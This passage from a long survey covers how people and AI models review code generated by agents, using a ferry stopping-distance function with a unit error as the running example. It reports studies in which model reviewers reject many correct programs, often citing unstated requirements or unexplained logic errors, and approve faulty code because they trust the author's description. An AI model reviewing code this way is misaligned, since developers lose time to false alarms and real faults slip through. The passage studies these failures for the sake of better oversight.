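*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) measured how often reviewers mention code outside the diff. Of 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests in 2,034 GitHub repositories, 6.5% named an existing item that the pull request didn't touch, such as a function that the new documentation should have recommended. The odds of such a comment were 35% higher for each tenfold increase in the number of code files. Pull requests written by people showed a similar pattern.

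The true share is probably higher than 6.5%, because Farrag's program misses many references. Reviewers can also open a file without mentioning it. But the program only recognises items in the repository, and the ferry's manual and specification may be somewhere else.

### Spinellis's argument

The diff would hide the same things if a person had written the function. In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (2026), the computer scientist Diomidis Spinellis argues that generated code makes the task harder still, for four reasons:

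- **No test of understanding.** A developer who changes unfamiliar code by hand has to understand it, or the change will probably fail. A developer can approve a generated change that passes its tests without understanding it.
- **Overconfidence.** People judge their own understanding badly. For example, they tend to think they can explain how a can opener or a sewing machine works in far more depth than they really can.
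- **Plausible mistakes.** Human mistakes have many causes, such as a slip or an overloaded memory, and a reviewer who thinks differently can often spot them. A model produces code that looks right even when it is wrong.
- **Automation bias.** People check less when an automated system gives them an answer, and they are less likely to notice problems that the system failed to address, such as a missing test.

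The first reason is strongest when nobody has worked through the code, which is possible when an agent wrote it. A colleague who wrote a change probably understood it, even if the reviewer does not fully understand it.

The third reason is less convincing for unit errors. The line that squares the raw speed looks the same whoever wrote it, and the Mars Climate Orbiter's human-written code was plausible enough to pass its checks. Spinellis also relies on general psychological research, so the argument needs testing on code review.

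### Do reviewers trust generated code too easily?

Most reviewers say they trust generated code less than code written by people. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, 78% of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-authored pull requests. Each person answered matching questions about changes written by people and by AI.

| Answer | Human-authored | AI-authored |
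|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Low or very low initial trust | 6.7% | 40.2% |
| Approve mainly after reasoning through critical cases themselves | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Block approval if part of the change remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Pause the review if ownership is unclear | 14.6% | 29.3% |

These answers describe how people think they review, which may be more careful than how they do review. Results from experiments that observed behaviour are more mixed.

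Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions*, asked 385 participants to review a set of changes and accept or reject a proposed revision that was either correct or incorrect. The researchers varied the complexity of the code and whether a label attributed the revision to a human or an AI. Participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. The label had no statistically supported effect, and the researchers found no sign that it changed the effect of complexity.

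Two smaller experiments suggest that people are more careful with code when they know a machine wrote it. Rahman and colleagues describe one by Huang, Leach and colleagues, in which 37 students accepted pull requests slightly less often when a label attributed them to a machine. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2024 laboratory study by Tang, Chen and colleagues, in which 28 participants could not reliably recognise generated code unaided. Those who knew a machine had written the code searched and verified more and repaired it better, but they also had a higher mental workload.

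There is little evidence that labeling code as AI-written makes reviewers careless. But the experiments on this mostly tested the effect of people's beliefs about the author, and code that reads well could still mislead a reviewer who distrusts its source.

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) studied plausible mistakes more directly. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a condition is false. The researchers showed 86 Python programmers short functions with assertions that older OpenAI models had written to check the functions' results. Participants judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases.

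In one example from the paper, a function should return "true" if any two numbers in a list are close together. The assertion that checks its result was meant to avoid comparing a number with itself, but it skips every pair of equal numbers. If the list is 2, 2, the function correctly returns "true", but the assertion raises an error.

The experiment shows that programmers can be confident and wrong about generated code. It had no human-written assertions for comparison, so it doesn't show whether programmers would do better with a colleague's mistakes.

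### Does volume shorten attention?

*Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (Dorner, Thode and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 developers at five companies, who reported spending a median of three hours a week on code review. Of these developers, 47% expected to spend more time on it in five years, and 23% expected to spend less. If a reviewer has three hours, 12 changes can get 15 minutes each, but 36 changes can get only five minutes each, which leaves little time to look up a sensor's manual.

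Some evidence suggests attention falls with repetition. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests over seven months in 2025.

| | First tenth of each person's reviews | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

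The agents' pull requests did not get smaller over this period, and approval of human pull requests in the same repositories fell. Yu and colleagues think habituation explains the rise in approval of the agents' pull requests better than justified trust does, because reviewers commented less as they approved more. But better code would also attract fewer comments. The study did not measure code quality, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the agents may have improved.

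*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that oversight was increasing by a different measure. In its GitHub data, the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near the human level of about 14% by early 2026. However, for 40.1% of agent pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had invoked the agent. The comparable figure for human pull requests was 21.5%. Whether agents' code gets more or less independent review than human code depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as the author.

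Because the data could support opposite conclusions, Agarwal and colleagues turned to practitioners' explanations. They used language models to label 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads, then built a theory with 26 factors and 67 relationships between them. They mainly argue that the effect of AI on software depends on reviewers' expertise and how a team organises review. The theory summarises opinion, and they present it as one to be tested.

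Very high volume seems to reduce the chance that anyone else reviews a change. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI research projects. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate for AI pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. But for accounts that used automation to merge at least 300 pull requests in a quarter, the rate was below 30%.

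### Do reviewers face more faults?

Reviewers could also miss more errors because generated code contains more of them. In a document that Agarwal and colleagues collected, CodeRabbit claims that AI-written code has 1.7 times as many issues as human-written code. CodeRabbit sells automated code review, so it benefits if customers believe this.

In an independent study, *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025) found that code from three models was simpler than human-written code and had fewer maintainability problems, but had more unused code and more high-risk security flaws.

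*Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) studied 3.52 million code changes at Google and found that AI-generated C++ code took more effort to review. Google sells AI coding tools, so it has little interest in exaggerating their faults. The trade publication LeadDev reports that the AI-generated code drew 1.39 times as many comments and 1.92 times as many discussions that blocked approval. In open-source projects, *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human code.

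More discussion of generated code could mean that the code has more faults, that reviewers examine it more closely, or both. It suggests that many reviewers do more than approve the code. But a reviewer can comment at length on naming and style without asking what unit the speed log uses. None of these studies counted unit mismatches.

### Missing reasons and shared assumptions

When an agent wrote the code, the person who opened the pull request may not be able to tell a reviewer why a function has no unit conversion. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman et al., 2026), which reports on the same 239 practitioners, found that respondents wanted AI-authored changes to have a limited scope, reasons that fitted the project, evidence beyond passing tests, and a person who would take responsibility for the code after the merge. They did not reject such changes outright.

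In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, explanations of the assertions did not improve accuracy overall. Inaccurate or incomplete explanations cut the odds of a correct judgment by 42% compared with accurate ones. They also raised average confidence to 4.25 out of 5, from 3.99 with no explanation.

The most useful explanation for the ferry change would state an assumption that the reviewer can check. For example, "Assumes the speed log reports metres per second" gives the reviewer a reason to open the manual, while "Calculates the stopping distance in metres" only repeats what the code appears to do.

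Even then, the reviewer might accept the assumption because they share it. An engineer who learned the formula in metres and seconds may read "speed" as metres per second, just as the model did, while a ship's officer may expect knots. A shared assumption had this effect in the Mars Climate Orbiter's acceptance test, but none of the review experiments above tested for it, so it is the least supported of the proposed causes.

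*Modern Code Review Performance and Human Factors* summarizes 18 studies, one of which examined over 100,000 reviews in open-source projects and found that expertise in the relevant part of a system was a good indicator of review quality. This evidence is indirect. A reviewer who has worked with the speed log would probably know that it reports knots, but expertise could also improve reviews in many other ways.

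### When a machine-written review comes first

Many teams now give the reviewer an automated review to start from. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested how this affects 29 developers with an average of 11 years' programming experience. The researchers planted 48 issues in 12 small programs, ranging from duplicated code to logic errors, and the developers carried out 72 reviews. They had no help for some reviews and a review by GPT-4 for others. For the rest, they received a review that listed every planted issue, and the researchers told them that a machine had written it.

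The developers kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 raised. They reported more minor issues than unaided developers, but no more serious ones. They also concentrated on the lines that the automated review mentioned, while unaided developers commented on a wider variety of places in the code. Neither kind of automated review saved time, because the developers had to understand each comment and check it against the code. Neither kind made them more confident.

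In the ferry change, an automated reviewer might suggest giving the number 0.1 a name. That would be fair, but it would draw attention to the deceleration and away from the speed. The missing age check has no line for a reviewer to comment on.

Most of the planted issues concerned maintainability, so the experiment had limited power to detect a difference in serious errors. GPT-4 is also an old model now. Current automated reviewers find far more bugs, but *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found that they still do worse on bugs that require looking beyond the diff. If the automated review misses a unit error, a human who concentrates on its comments may well miss it too.

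### Changing what reviewers see

One cheap change is to put units in names. Suppose the ferry project requires this for every physical quantity.

```diff
+def stopping_distance_m(speed_knots):
+    return speed_knots**2 / (2 * 0.1)
```

A reviewer can now suspect the error without opening the manual, because the function squares a speed in knots and returns metres with no conversion. They could still miss a wrong conversion factor, such as 0.447. A shared constant called "MPS_PER_KNOT" would avoid that, because someone could check its value once and every function could use it.

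None of the review experiments above tested variable names that include units. Such names can also be wrong, for instance if the ferry gets a new speed log that reports metres per second and nobody renames the variable. Kaufman and Murali tested explanations rather than names, but their results suggest that a misleading name could be worse than a vague one.

To expose an omission, the pull request can set the specification beside the code. The table below does this for the original diff.

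| Requirement | Code that meets it |
|---|---|
| Accept speed in knots | none |
| Return stopping distance in metres | return line, if the speed is converted first |
| Reject readings older than 2 seconds | none |

The reviewer can now start from each requirement and look for the matching code, so the missing check appears as an empty entry in the table. This won't catch every error. Kaufman and Murali's participants had a description of each function and still misjudged half of the incorrect assertions. When ten other programmers thought aloud during the same task, many compared the assertion with the description piece by piece, which may help explain why they missed some logical errors. If an agent fills in the table, the reviewer also has to check that the code it cites meets the requirement.

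A checklist can prompt the same search when there is no such table. For the ferry, two questions would cover both errors: "Which document gives the unit of each input?" and "Which requirements have no code in this change?" Pointing reviewers to a kind of bug they rarely consider can help them find it. A general question such as "Is the code correct?" would probably do little, because it doesn't direct reviewers to the manual or the specification.

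Teams can also keep changes small and simple. Reviewers tend to be more effective on small changes, and Singh and colleagues found that complexity leads people to accept wrong revisions. But the ferry change adds only four lines of code and comments, so its size isn't the problem. Splitting it could make the unit error harder to find if the function were in one pull request and the line that passes it the speed log's reading were in another.

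## What automated reviewers catch and miss

A team can ask a language model to find faults in the code as written, or to judge whether the code meets a stated requirement. In the ferry's pull request, a model looking for faults reads the line that squares the speed, which is correct if the speed is in metres per second. A model checking the requirement reads that line next to the sentence "the speed log reports knots", which makes the missing conversion much easier to see.

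In a similar example, a developer writing for O'Reilly describes asking Claude Code for an app to show when to leave home for the bus. The app read the transit data correctly, but it used the wrong stop ID and tracked buses going the other way. A reviewer could not have found this error without knowing which way the developer wanted to travel.

### Finding bugs in real changes

Yang and colleagues measured the first job with CRBugBench, a benchmark of 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects, each with a confirmed bug. Half of the bugs came from review comments that led developers to fix the code before the merge. For the other half, the researchers started from a later bug fix and traced the changed lines back to the pull request that introduced them. Language models filtered out weak cases. The researchers then checked 40 of the remaining bugs by hand and judged 37 to be real and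 detectable.

The review agents could explore the whole project, but nobody told them it contained a bug. An agent got credit if one of its five top-ranked comments identified the bug. Claude Opus 5 found 71.9% of the bugs, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 five months earlier. It found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. Half the bugs were, by design, ones that human reviewers had caught, so people and Opus 5 together would have found 82.1%.

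Some kinds of change and bug were much harder than others.

| Feature of the change or bug | Odds of detection, other things equal |
|---|---|
| Bug visible in the diff | 2.6 times as high |
| Severe bug | 1.9 times as high |
| Change mixes more kinds of files | 0.80 times as high for each extra kind |
| Larger change | 0.59 times as high for each standard deviation in size |
| Change that fixes another bug, compared with a new feature | 0.52 times as high |
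| Usability bug, compared with a functional one | 0.45 times as high |

Detection was up to 25.5% lower on 800 more tasks from two large private code bases at one company than on the open-source projects. In the private code, 22.8% of the bugs were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects, but this difference explained only a fifth of the gap. The models may also have seen some of the open-source code, and even its later fixes, during training.

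The six leading models opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs and commented on it in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. Across all the models, running code made up only about 8% of the agents' steps. Some agents also trusted the author's description of the code. In one change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request's description both described the intended behavior. The comment "to metres per second" beside the wrong factor of 0.447 could mislead a reviewer in the same way.

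### Why an omission is harder to find

The ferry's missing age check is a different problem, because there is no faulty line to diagnose. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem for sets of acceptable answers, such as the answer key to a quiz. The true set, *S\**, contains every acceptable answer, and the draft, *Ŝ*, contains the answers someone has written down. The draft can include answers that don't belong in the true set (over-inclusions) and leave out answers that do (omissions). Judging means deciding whether one given item belongs, while authoring means producing the whole set.

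Suppose the task is to list the words with a double letter among "ferry", "harbour", "speed", "metre" and "mooring". The true set is "ferry", "speed" and "mooring". A draft that lists "ferry", "speed" and "metre" has one over-inclusion, "metre", and one omission, "mooring". The argument about reviewing such a draft runs as follows:

1. Give the reviewer a perfect judge, which always answers correctly whether a named item belongs.
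2. The reviewer can ask about each item in the draft. One question about "metre" exposes the over-inclusion.
3. To expose the omission, the reviewer must first think of "mooring". That is part of authoring the set, which is the job the draft's author got wrong.
4. If there are too many possible items to ask about, and the reviewer doesn't know how many belong, two different true sets can give the same answers to every question asked. The draft may be complete for one and incomplete for the other, and the reviewer can't tell which is the case.
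5. A review that only deletes errors can therefore improve the draft's precision (the share of its items that belong) but not its recall (the share of the true set that it contains). Deleting "metre" raises precision from two thirds to 100% and leaves recall at two thirds.

This argument applies to people as well as models. Chen and colleagues stress that a reviewer can notice an omission but can't certify that nothing is missing. Knowing how many items the full set contains helps a reviewer detect that something is missing, but not identify it. The five-word example is easier than most real cases because the reviewer can check every word.

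To test the argument, the researchers gave models answer keys for 240 synonym questions. Some keys were correct, some had two wrong words added, and some had two right words removed. The models had to say which words to remove or add. Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, caught 86% of the wrong words and recovered 15% of the missing ones. The 72B version recovered 37.5% of the missing words but proposed more than five unsupported additions to each correct key.

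That second figure matters because a reviewer that always adds words will sometimes add the right one. The researchers compared how often OpenAI's GPT-5.1 caught a planted error with how often it proposed the same kind of edit to a correct key. They used the synonym questions and a second task, which had letter rules like the one above and showed the model all 15 candidate words.

| Task | Planted error | Caught | Same kind of edit to a correct key | Difference (points) |
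|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter rules | wrong word added | 94.3% | 64.0% | +30.3 |
| Letter rules | right word removed | 63.6% | 54.4% | +9.2 |
| Synonyms | wrong word added | 85.8% | 65.4% | +20.4 |
| Synonyms | right word removed | 56.9% | 84.2% | −27.3 |

GPT-5.1 detected added words at a rate well above its false-alarm rate. Its detection rate for missing words was statistically indistinguishable from its false-alarm rate on letter rules, and it did worse on synonyms.

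Reasoning might narrow this difference. In the main experiments, models answered without reasoning first. When GPT-5.1 could reason, it wrote almost perfect lists for the letter rules. The experiments also didn't test reviewers given a checklist or the expected number of items.

### From answer keys to code

Chen and colleagues don't claim that their detection results apply to code, and a missing check differs from a missing synonym because code is finite. A reviewer who knows the rule "reject readings older than 2 seconds" can search the function and its callers for code that enforces it. The reviewer is then judging a named item, which models do fairly well.

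Without the specification, a reviewer has to think of a rule before noticing that the code breaks it. An experienced reviewer, human or model, may well suggest handling old readings, but could not know that the limit is 2 seconds or be sure that no other rule is missing. Supplying the specification removes most of this difficulty, but a reviewer who checks only the listed rules won't find a rule that the specification omits.

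Some evidence supports this distinction. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), Jin and Chen gave five models a requirement and a faulty program, and compared the models' explanations with the known fault. When the models correctly rejected a program with missing logic, they named that kind of fault in 81% of their explanations, the highest share for any of the six fault types. This may overstate their ability, because they often blamed missing steps even when the real fault was something else, and so would sometimes have been right by chance.

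### Correct code that reviewers reject

A reviewer that checks code against a requirement can also reject code that meets it. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (Jin and Chen, 2025) tested three models on correct programs from standard benchmarks. On the short HumanEval problems, GPT-4o accepted 52.4% of the correct programs when it had to answer only yes or no, 22.0% when it also had to explain its answer, and 11.0% when it had to explain its answer and propose a fix for any program it rejected.

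The earlier study used only correct programs, so a model that approved everything would have scored 100%. The 2026 study fixed this by pairing each correct program with a faulty one for more than 700 tasks. The table shows the share of correct HumanEval programs that each model rejected.

| Model | Yes or no | With an explanation | With an explanation and a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
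| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |

Asking only for an explanation had mixed effects. When the models also had to offer a fix, they all rejected more correct programs and accepted fewer faulty ones, so they became stricter but no better at telling correct programs from faulty ones. The exact rates varied between studies. With a yes-or-no question, GPT-4o rejected nearly half of the correct HumanEval programs in the 2025 study and about a quarter in 2026.

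In 48.2% of their explanations for wrong rejections, the five models claimed a logic error, often without giving an input that would expose it. In another 14.1%, they cited a requirement that nobody had stated. Chen and colleagues found a similar problem in tests written by models. Without reasoning, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote test suites that accepted only 36% and 44% of correct programs, respectively. Most of the bad suites examined from Qwen2.5-14B ran properly but checked for the wrong result. Discarding every suite that rejected a known correct program cut false rejections to about 5% or less, but it also removed most of the suites.

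Running the code can also reduce false rejections. Jin and Chen built a filter that tests both the original program and the reviewer's proposed fix. If the original passes and the fix fails, or if both pass and behave the same way, the filter overturns the rejection. Averaged over the five models, false rejections on HumanEval fell from 54.8% to 16.3%, while slightly more faulty programs got through. But the filter relied on the benchmark's trusted tests. In the ferry project, the test expects the wrong answer of 500 metres. If a reviewer correctly added the factor of 0.5144, the fix would fail the test and the filter would overturn the rejection of the faulty code.

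### What false alarms cost

False alarms do the most damage when faults are rare. Let *p* be the share of changes that are faulty, *d* the share of faulty changes that the reviewer rejects, and *f* the share of correct changes that it rejects. The share of rejections that are justified is then

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose 50 of 1,000 changes are faulty, and GPT-4o reviews them with the error rates it had on HumanEval.

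| Request | Faulty changes rejected | Correct changes rejected | Justified rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 49 | 249 | 16% |
| With an explanation and a fix | 50 | 695 | 7% |

With the longer request, the reviewer catches one more fault and raises 446 more false alarms. At ten minutes each, those would take about 74 hours to check. A developer who finds that 14 of the last 15 rejections were wrong will probably read the next one less carefully, and may overlook a real fault such as the one involving knots.

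GPT-4o is old, and newer models may do better. CRBugBench can't show whether they do, because it scores only whether a review finds the known bug. Claude Opus 5 made about six comments per review, and the benchmark doesn't record how many of the comments on other issues were useful. A team needs to know that as well as the detection rate before it lets a model block changes.

### Checking one requirement at a time

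*LLM-Based Static Verification of Code Against Natural-Language Requirements* (Zhou, Towey and Chen, 2026) describes how the carmaker NIO used Claude Opus 4.6 to check the security of its vehicles' Wi-Fi software. One agent turned the requirements into checkable rules and listed ambiguous or contradictory statements separately. A second agent then looked for code that met or broke each rule. The first agent's results varied between runs, so the team merged the rules from up to three runs.

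The first agent reported 75 problems in 222 requirement items. One password rule came with an example that broke it, and nobody had noticed for more than a year. Another item required the hotspot to turn off when the system was "not in use" without defining the phrase. Given the ferry's specification, the agent would list "ignore stale readings" as a problem and turn "reject readings older than 2 seconds" into a rule.

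The second agent reported eight rules as failed or uncertain, although the code had already passed its tests. One finding was a high-priority bug, which the developers fixed. The team found no false alarms among the findings it inspected, though it couldn't settle a few because records linking requirements to code were incomplete. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one project and was reported by people involved in it. The team didn't measure how many rules the first agent missed or how many violations the second one overlooked, so the report gives little idea of how many omissions would get through.

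Projects without a written specification can sometimes recover requirements from other records. The developer writing for O'Reilly used an AI tool to derive rules for Gson, a Google library for reading data, from years of user complaints. One rule exposed a bug in which Gson accepted duplicate entries if the first was empty. The developer built the tool and is promoting it, but the project merged the fix, which is independent evidence that the bug was real.

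### Does a second model help?

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that having a different model review the code, as is often suggested, may achieve little if the reviewer sees only the code, because it may share the blind spots of the model that wrote it, just as tests can contain the same misreading as the code.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 code modules, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by fresh sessions of Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by another model together found 56.7%. The models noticed somewhat different things, but the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by OpenAI's GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from a stronger reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, was no better than Claude at reviewing Claude's work.

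It also matters which model writes the code and which reviews it. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 wrote and reviewed solutions to 116 programming-contest problems. The reviewer couldn't run the code and had to return a final version.

| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% correct | 91.4% | 82.8% |
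| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% correct | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it fixed three and broke 13, so false alarms are still a problem with models much newer than GPT-4o. Claude's review improved GPT-5.5's programs a lot, but GPT-5.5 got most of the same gain by reviewing its own work. Programs that Claude wrote alone were about as good as those GPT-5.5 wrote and Claude reviewed, at roughly half the cost.

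Yang and colleagues found no clear benefit from mixing models. Combining three reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol raised detection by 2.4 points for bugs that people had caught before the merge and by 4.6 points for bugs found later. Combining reviews from three different models raised it by 1.2 and 3.8 points, respectively.

Giving the reviewer different evidence may help more than changing the model. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) cites an experiment in which several models voted on risky proposals. They approved 62.9% when they all read the same evidence, while a check based on independent sources approved 22.9%. In the ferry example, a second model that reads the same diff will see the same "speed" with no unit. Even a new session of the first model could find the error if it had the speed log's manual.

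### General and pointed questions

The wording of the request may matter as much as the choice of reviewer. In *The Bug That Shipped* (2026), @KatanaLarp, a pseudonymous developer, had five leading models write code for ten situations that often cause failures in live systems and then review it. The models caught 13% of the faults that appear only after deployment when asked for general concerns, and all of them when asked a pointed question. For example, the models wrote a scheduler that would run every task twice if there were two copies of the service. Four of the five never mentioned this in a general review, but all of them explained it when asked what would happen with two copies.

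The pointed question has an advantage in this comparison because it gives away much of the answer. The reported results also don't show how often such questions produce false alarms on correct code. Still, the experiment suggests that a model can miss a problem in review even when it could explain that problem if asked about it directly.

A more cautious approach is to have the model list the parts of the requirement before checking the code for each one. In the 2025 study by Jin and Chen, this led models to accept more correct programs in seven of nine comparisons, and GPT-4o's acceptance rate on HumanEval rose from 52.4% to 72.0%. The study included no faulty programs, so the models may just have become more lenient. Song found that reviewers did no better when they also had the author's original request, and the two weaker models did slightly worse. But Song gave them the whole request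 at once, not one rule at a time, and didn't test whether the differences were significant.

None of these experiments included a question about units. The best question for a model is probably specific but neutral, like those on a human reviewer's checklist, such as "What unit does the speed log report, and which line converts it?" A question like "Does this code wrongly treat knots as metres per second?" suggests that there is an error, which may lead models to reject even more correct code than the large amount they already do.

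## Type systems and analysers that check units

Ordinary compilers accept code with a missing unit conversion, but some languages and tools make the unit part of a number's type, so they can reject the error before the code runs. These checks follow fixed rules and do not assume a default unit, but they depend on people or models labelling the numbers correctly.

### Units as lists of exponents

A checker can store a unit as a list of exponents, one for each base unit. A newton is a kilogram-metre per second squared, so its exponents are kg 1, m 1 and s −2. Multiplying two quantities adds their exponents, so a mass (kg 1) times an acceleration (m 1, s −2) gives newtons. Dividing subtracts the exponents and squaring doubles them. Two units are the same only if all their exponents match.

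The checker then applies a few rules to every calculation in the program. Suppose *x* is in unit *u* and *y* is in unit *v*.

| Operation | Requirement | Unit of the result |
|---|---|---|
| *x* + *y* | *u* and *v* are the same unit | *u* |
| *x* × *y* | none | *u* × *v* (add the exponents) |
| convert *x* to unit *w* | *u* and *w* have the same dimension | *w* |

Subtraction and comparison follow the rule for addition, so a program can't compare an age in milliseconds with a limit of 2 seconds until it converts one of them.

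The table below applies these rules to the ferry function that squares the raw reading in knots. One column tracks only dimensions and the other tracks units.

| Quantity | Exponents of length, time | Exponents of knot, metre, second |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, *v* | 1, −1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| *v*² | 2, −2 | 2, 0, 0 |
| Deceleration, *a* | 1, −2 | 0, 1, −2 |
| *v*²/(2*a*) | 1, 0 | 2, −1, 2 |
| Required result | 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |

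The function produces a value in knots² × seconds² ÷ metres where metres are required. Both are units of length, so only a checker that tracks units as well as dimensions rejects the function.

F#, a Microsoft programming language, has built-in support for units and follows the same rules for addition and multiplication. Its compiler rejects the first function below and accepts the second.

```fsharp
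// Rejected: the result is in kn^2 s^2/m, not m
let stoppingDistance (speed: float<kn>) : float<m> =
    speed * speed / (2.0 * 0.1<m/s^2>)

// Accepted
let stoppingDistance (speed: float<kn>) : float<m> =
    let v = speed * 0.5144<m/(s*kn)>
    v * v / (2.0 * 0.1<m/s^2>)
```

F# has no conversion operation, so the programmer writes the factor by hand and gives it a unit, here metres per second per knot. Allen points out that F# checks the factor's unit but not its number. The second function would therefore still compile with 0.447 in place of 0.5144, and would return 99.9 metres.

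| Fault in the ferry function | Dimensions only | Units, as in F# |
|---|---|---|
| No conversion, reading labelled as knots | accepts | rejects |
| No conversion, reading labelled as metres per second | accepts | accepts |
| Factor of 0.447, labelled as converting knots | accepts | accepts |
| No age check | accepts | accepts |

The same rules would catch several other errors described earlier, such as subtracting a draught in metres from a depth in feet. A project can also define dollars and cents, or degrees and radians, as separate units. But the rules don't cover the order of day and month or the direction of an axis, because these aren't units. Some different quantities also have identical exponents. Torque and energy are both kg 1, m 2, s −2, so a checker that compares only exponents would let a program add them.

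### What the rules guarantee

In 1997 Andrew Kennedy proved that the behaviour of a program that passes such a checker cannot depend on the size of its units. The proof covers languages that can't convert between units, and programs that don't contain a fixed amount of a unit, such as "1 metre". Suppose a function calculates speed from distance and time. If its user switches from metres to centimetres, the numbers for distance and speed both become 100 times as large. Kennedy's theorem guarantees this consistency for every covered program that passes the checker, without anyone having to run it.

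This determines most of the ferry's formula. Suppose a function takes a speed *v* in metres per second and a deceleration *a* in metres per second squared, and returns metres. For its answer to change correctly with the units, it must be proportional to *v* to some power *p* times *a* to some power *q*. Matching the exponents of the metre gives *p* + *q* = 1, and matching those of the second gives −*p* − 2*q* = 0. The only solution is *p* = 2 and *q* = −1, so for positive inputs, every function that passes is a constant times *v*²/*a*.

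The checker doesn't verify the constant's value. If a model leaves the 2 out of the formula, the function returns 264.6 metres at 10 knots instead of 132.3, and still passes the check.

The guarantee is also very restrictive, because real programs have to convert between units. Under Kennedy's conditions, a function that takes a speed in knots and a deceleration in metres per second squared, and returns a distance in metres, can only return zero, because no product of powers of those two units gives metres.

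### Adding conversion

Allen's small language does allow conversion, and Allen proved, with every theorem checked by computer, how much of Kennedy's guarantee still holds. Programs that convert units remain consistent when all the units of one dimension change by the same factor, because the ratio between the metre and the foot stays the same. If the metre changes and the foot doesn't, the ratio changes and a conversion between them gives a different answer. Allen also proved that the requirement for a single factor within each dimension can't be relaxed.

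In this language, the programmer declares how units are related and asks for a conversion by name, and the language works out the factor. A wrong factor can then enter only through a declaration, so Allen's checker looks for declarations that contradict one another. Suppose a library contains these three:

- 1 yard = 3 feet
- 1 foot = 0.3048 metres
- 1 yard = 0.9 metres

Suppose a program declares that a yard is 3 feet, a foot is 0.3048 metres and a yard is 0.9 metres. The last factor is a typo, since the first two make a yard 3 × 0.3048 = 0.9144 metres. Without a check, the result of converting yards to metres would depend on whether the conversion went through feet. Allen's checker multiplies the factors around the loop and gets 3 × 0.3048 ÷ 0.9 = 1.016. It rejects the declarations because the product would be exactly 1 if they were consistent. It also rejects declarations that leave two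 units of the same dimension unrelated, such as a set that lists the metre and the foot as lengths but gives no factor between them.

For the ferry, a library could define the knot as one nautical mile per hour, the nautical mile as 1,852 metres and the hour as 3,600 seconds. A knot is then about 0.51444 metres per second, so also declaring it as 0.447 would cause a contradiction. So would declaring it as 0.5144, the rounded value in the ferry function, because the check uses exact fractions. But if the library's only definition of a knot is 0.447 metres per second, the checker accepts it because nothing contradicts it.

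A separate analysis works out whether an error in the declared factors could change a program's answer. It gives one of three verdicts.

| Program | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Converts metres to feet and back | No error in the factors can change the answer |
| Converts metres to feet | An error changes the answer in proportion to the ratio of metre to foot |
| Converts one length from metres to feet, then adds another that was already in feet | No verdict |

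In the last program, a wrong factor would change only one of the sum's two parts, so no single ratio describes the effect.

The ferry's formula squares the converted speed. If the deceleration is an input, the rules for the second verdict give the square of the ratio of a knot to a metre per second. A conversion factor that is 1% too high would make the stopping distance about 2% too long, and a factor of 0.447 would make it 24.5% too short. A reviewer can see from this how much the declared size of the knot matters, but not whether it is right. If the deceleration is written into the program as 0.1 m/s², the analysis gives no verdict, because it does not cover programs that contain a fixed amount of a unit.

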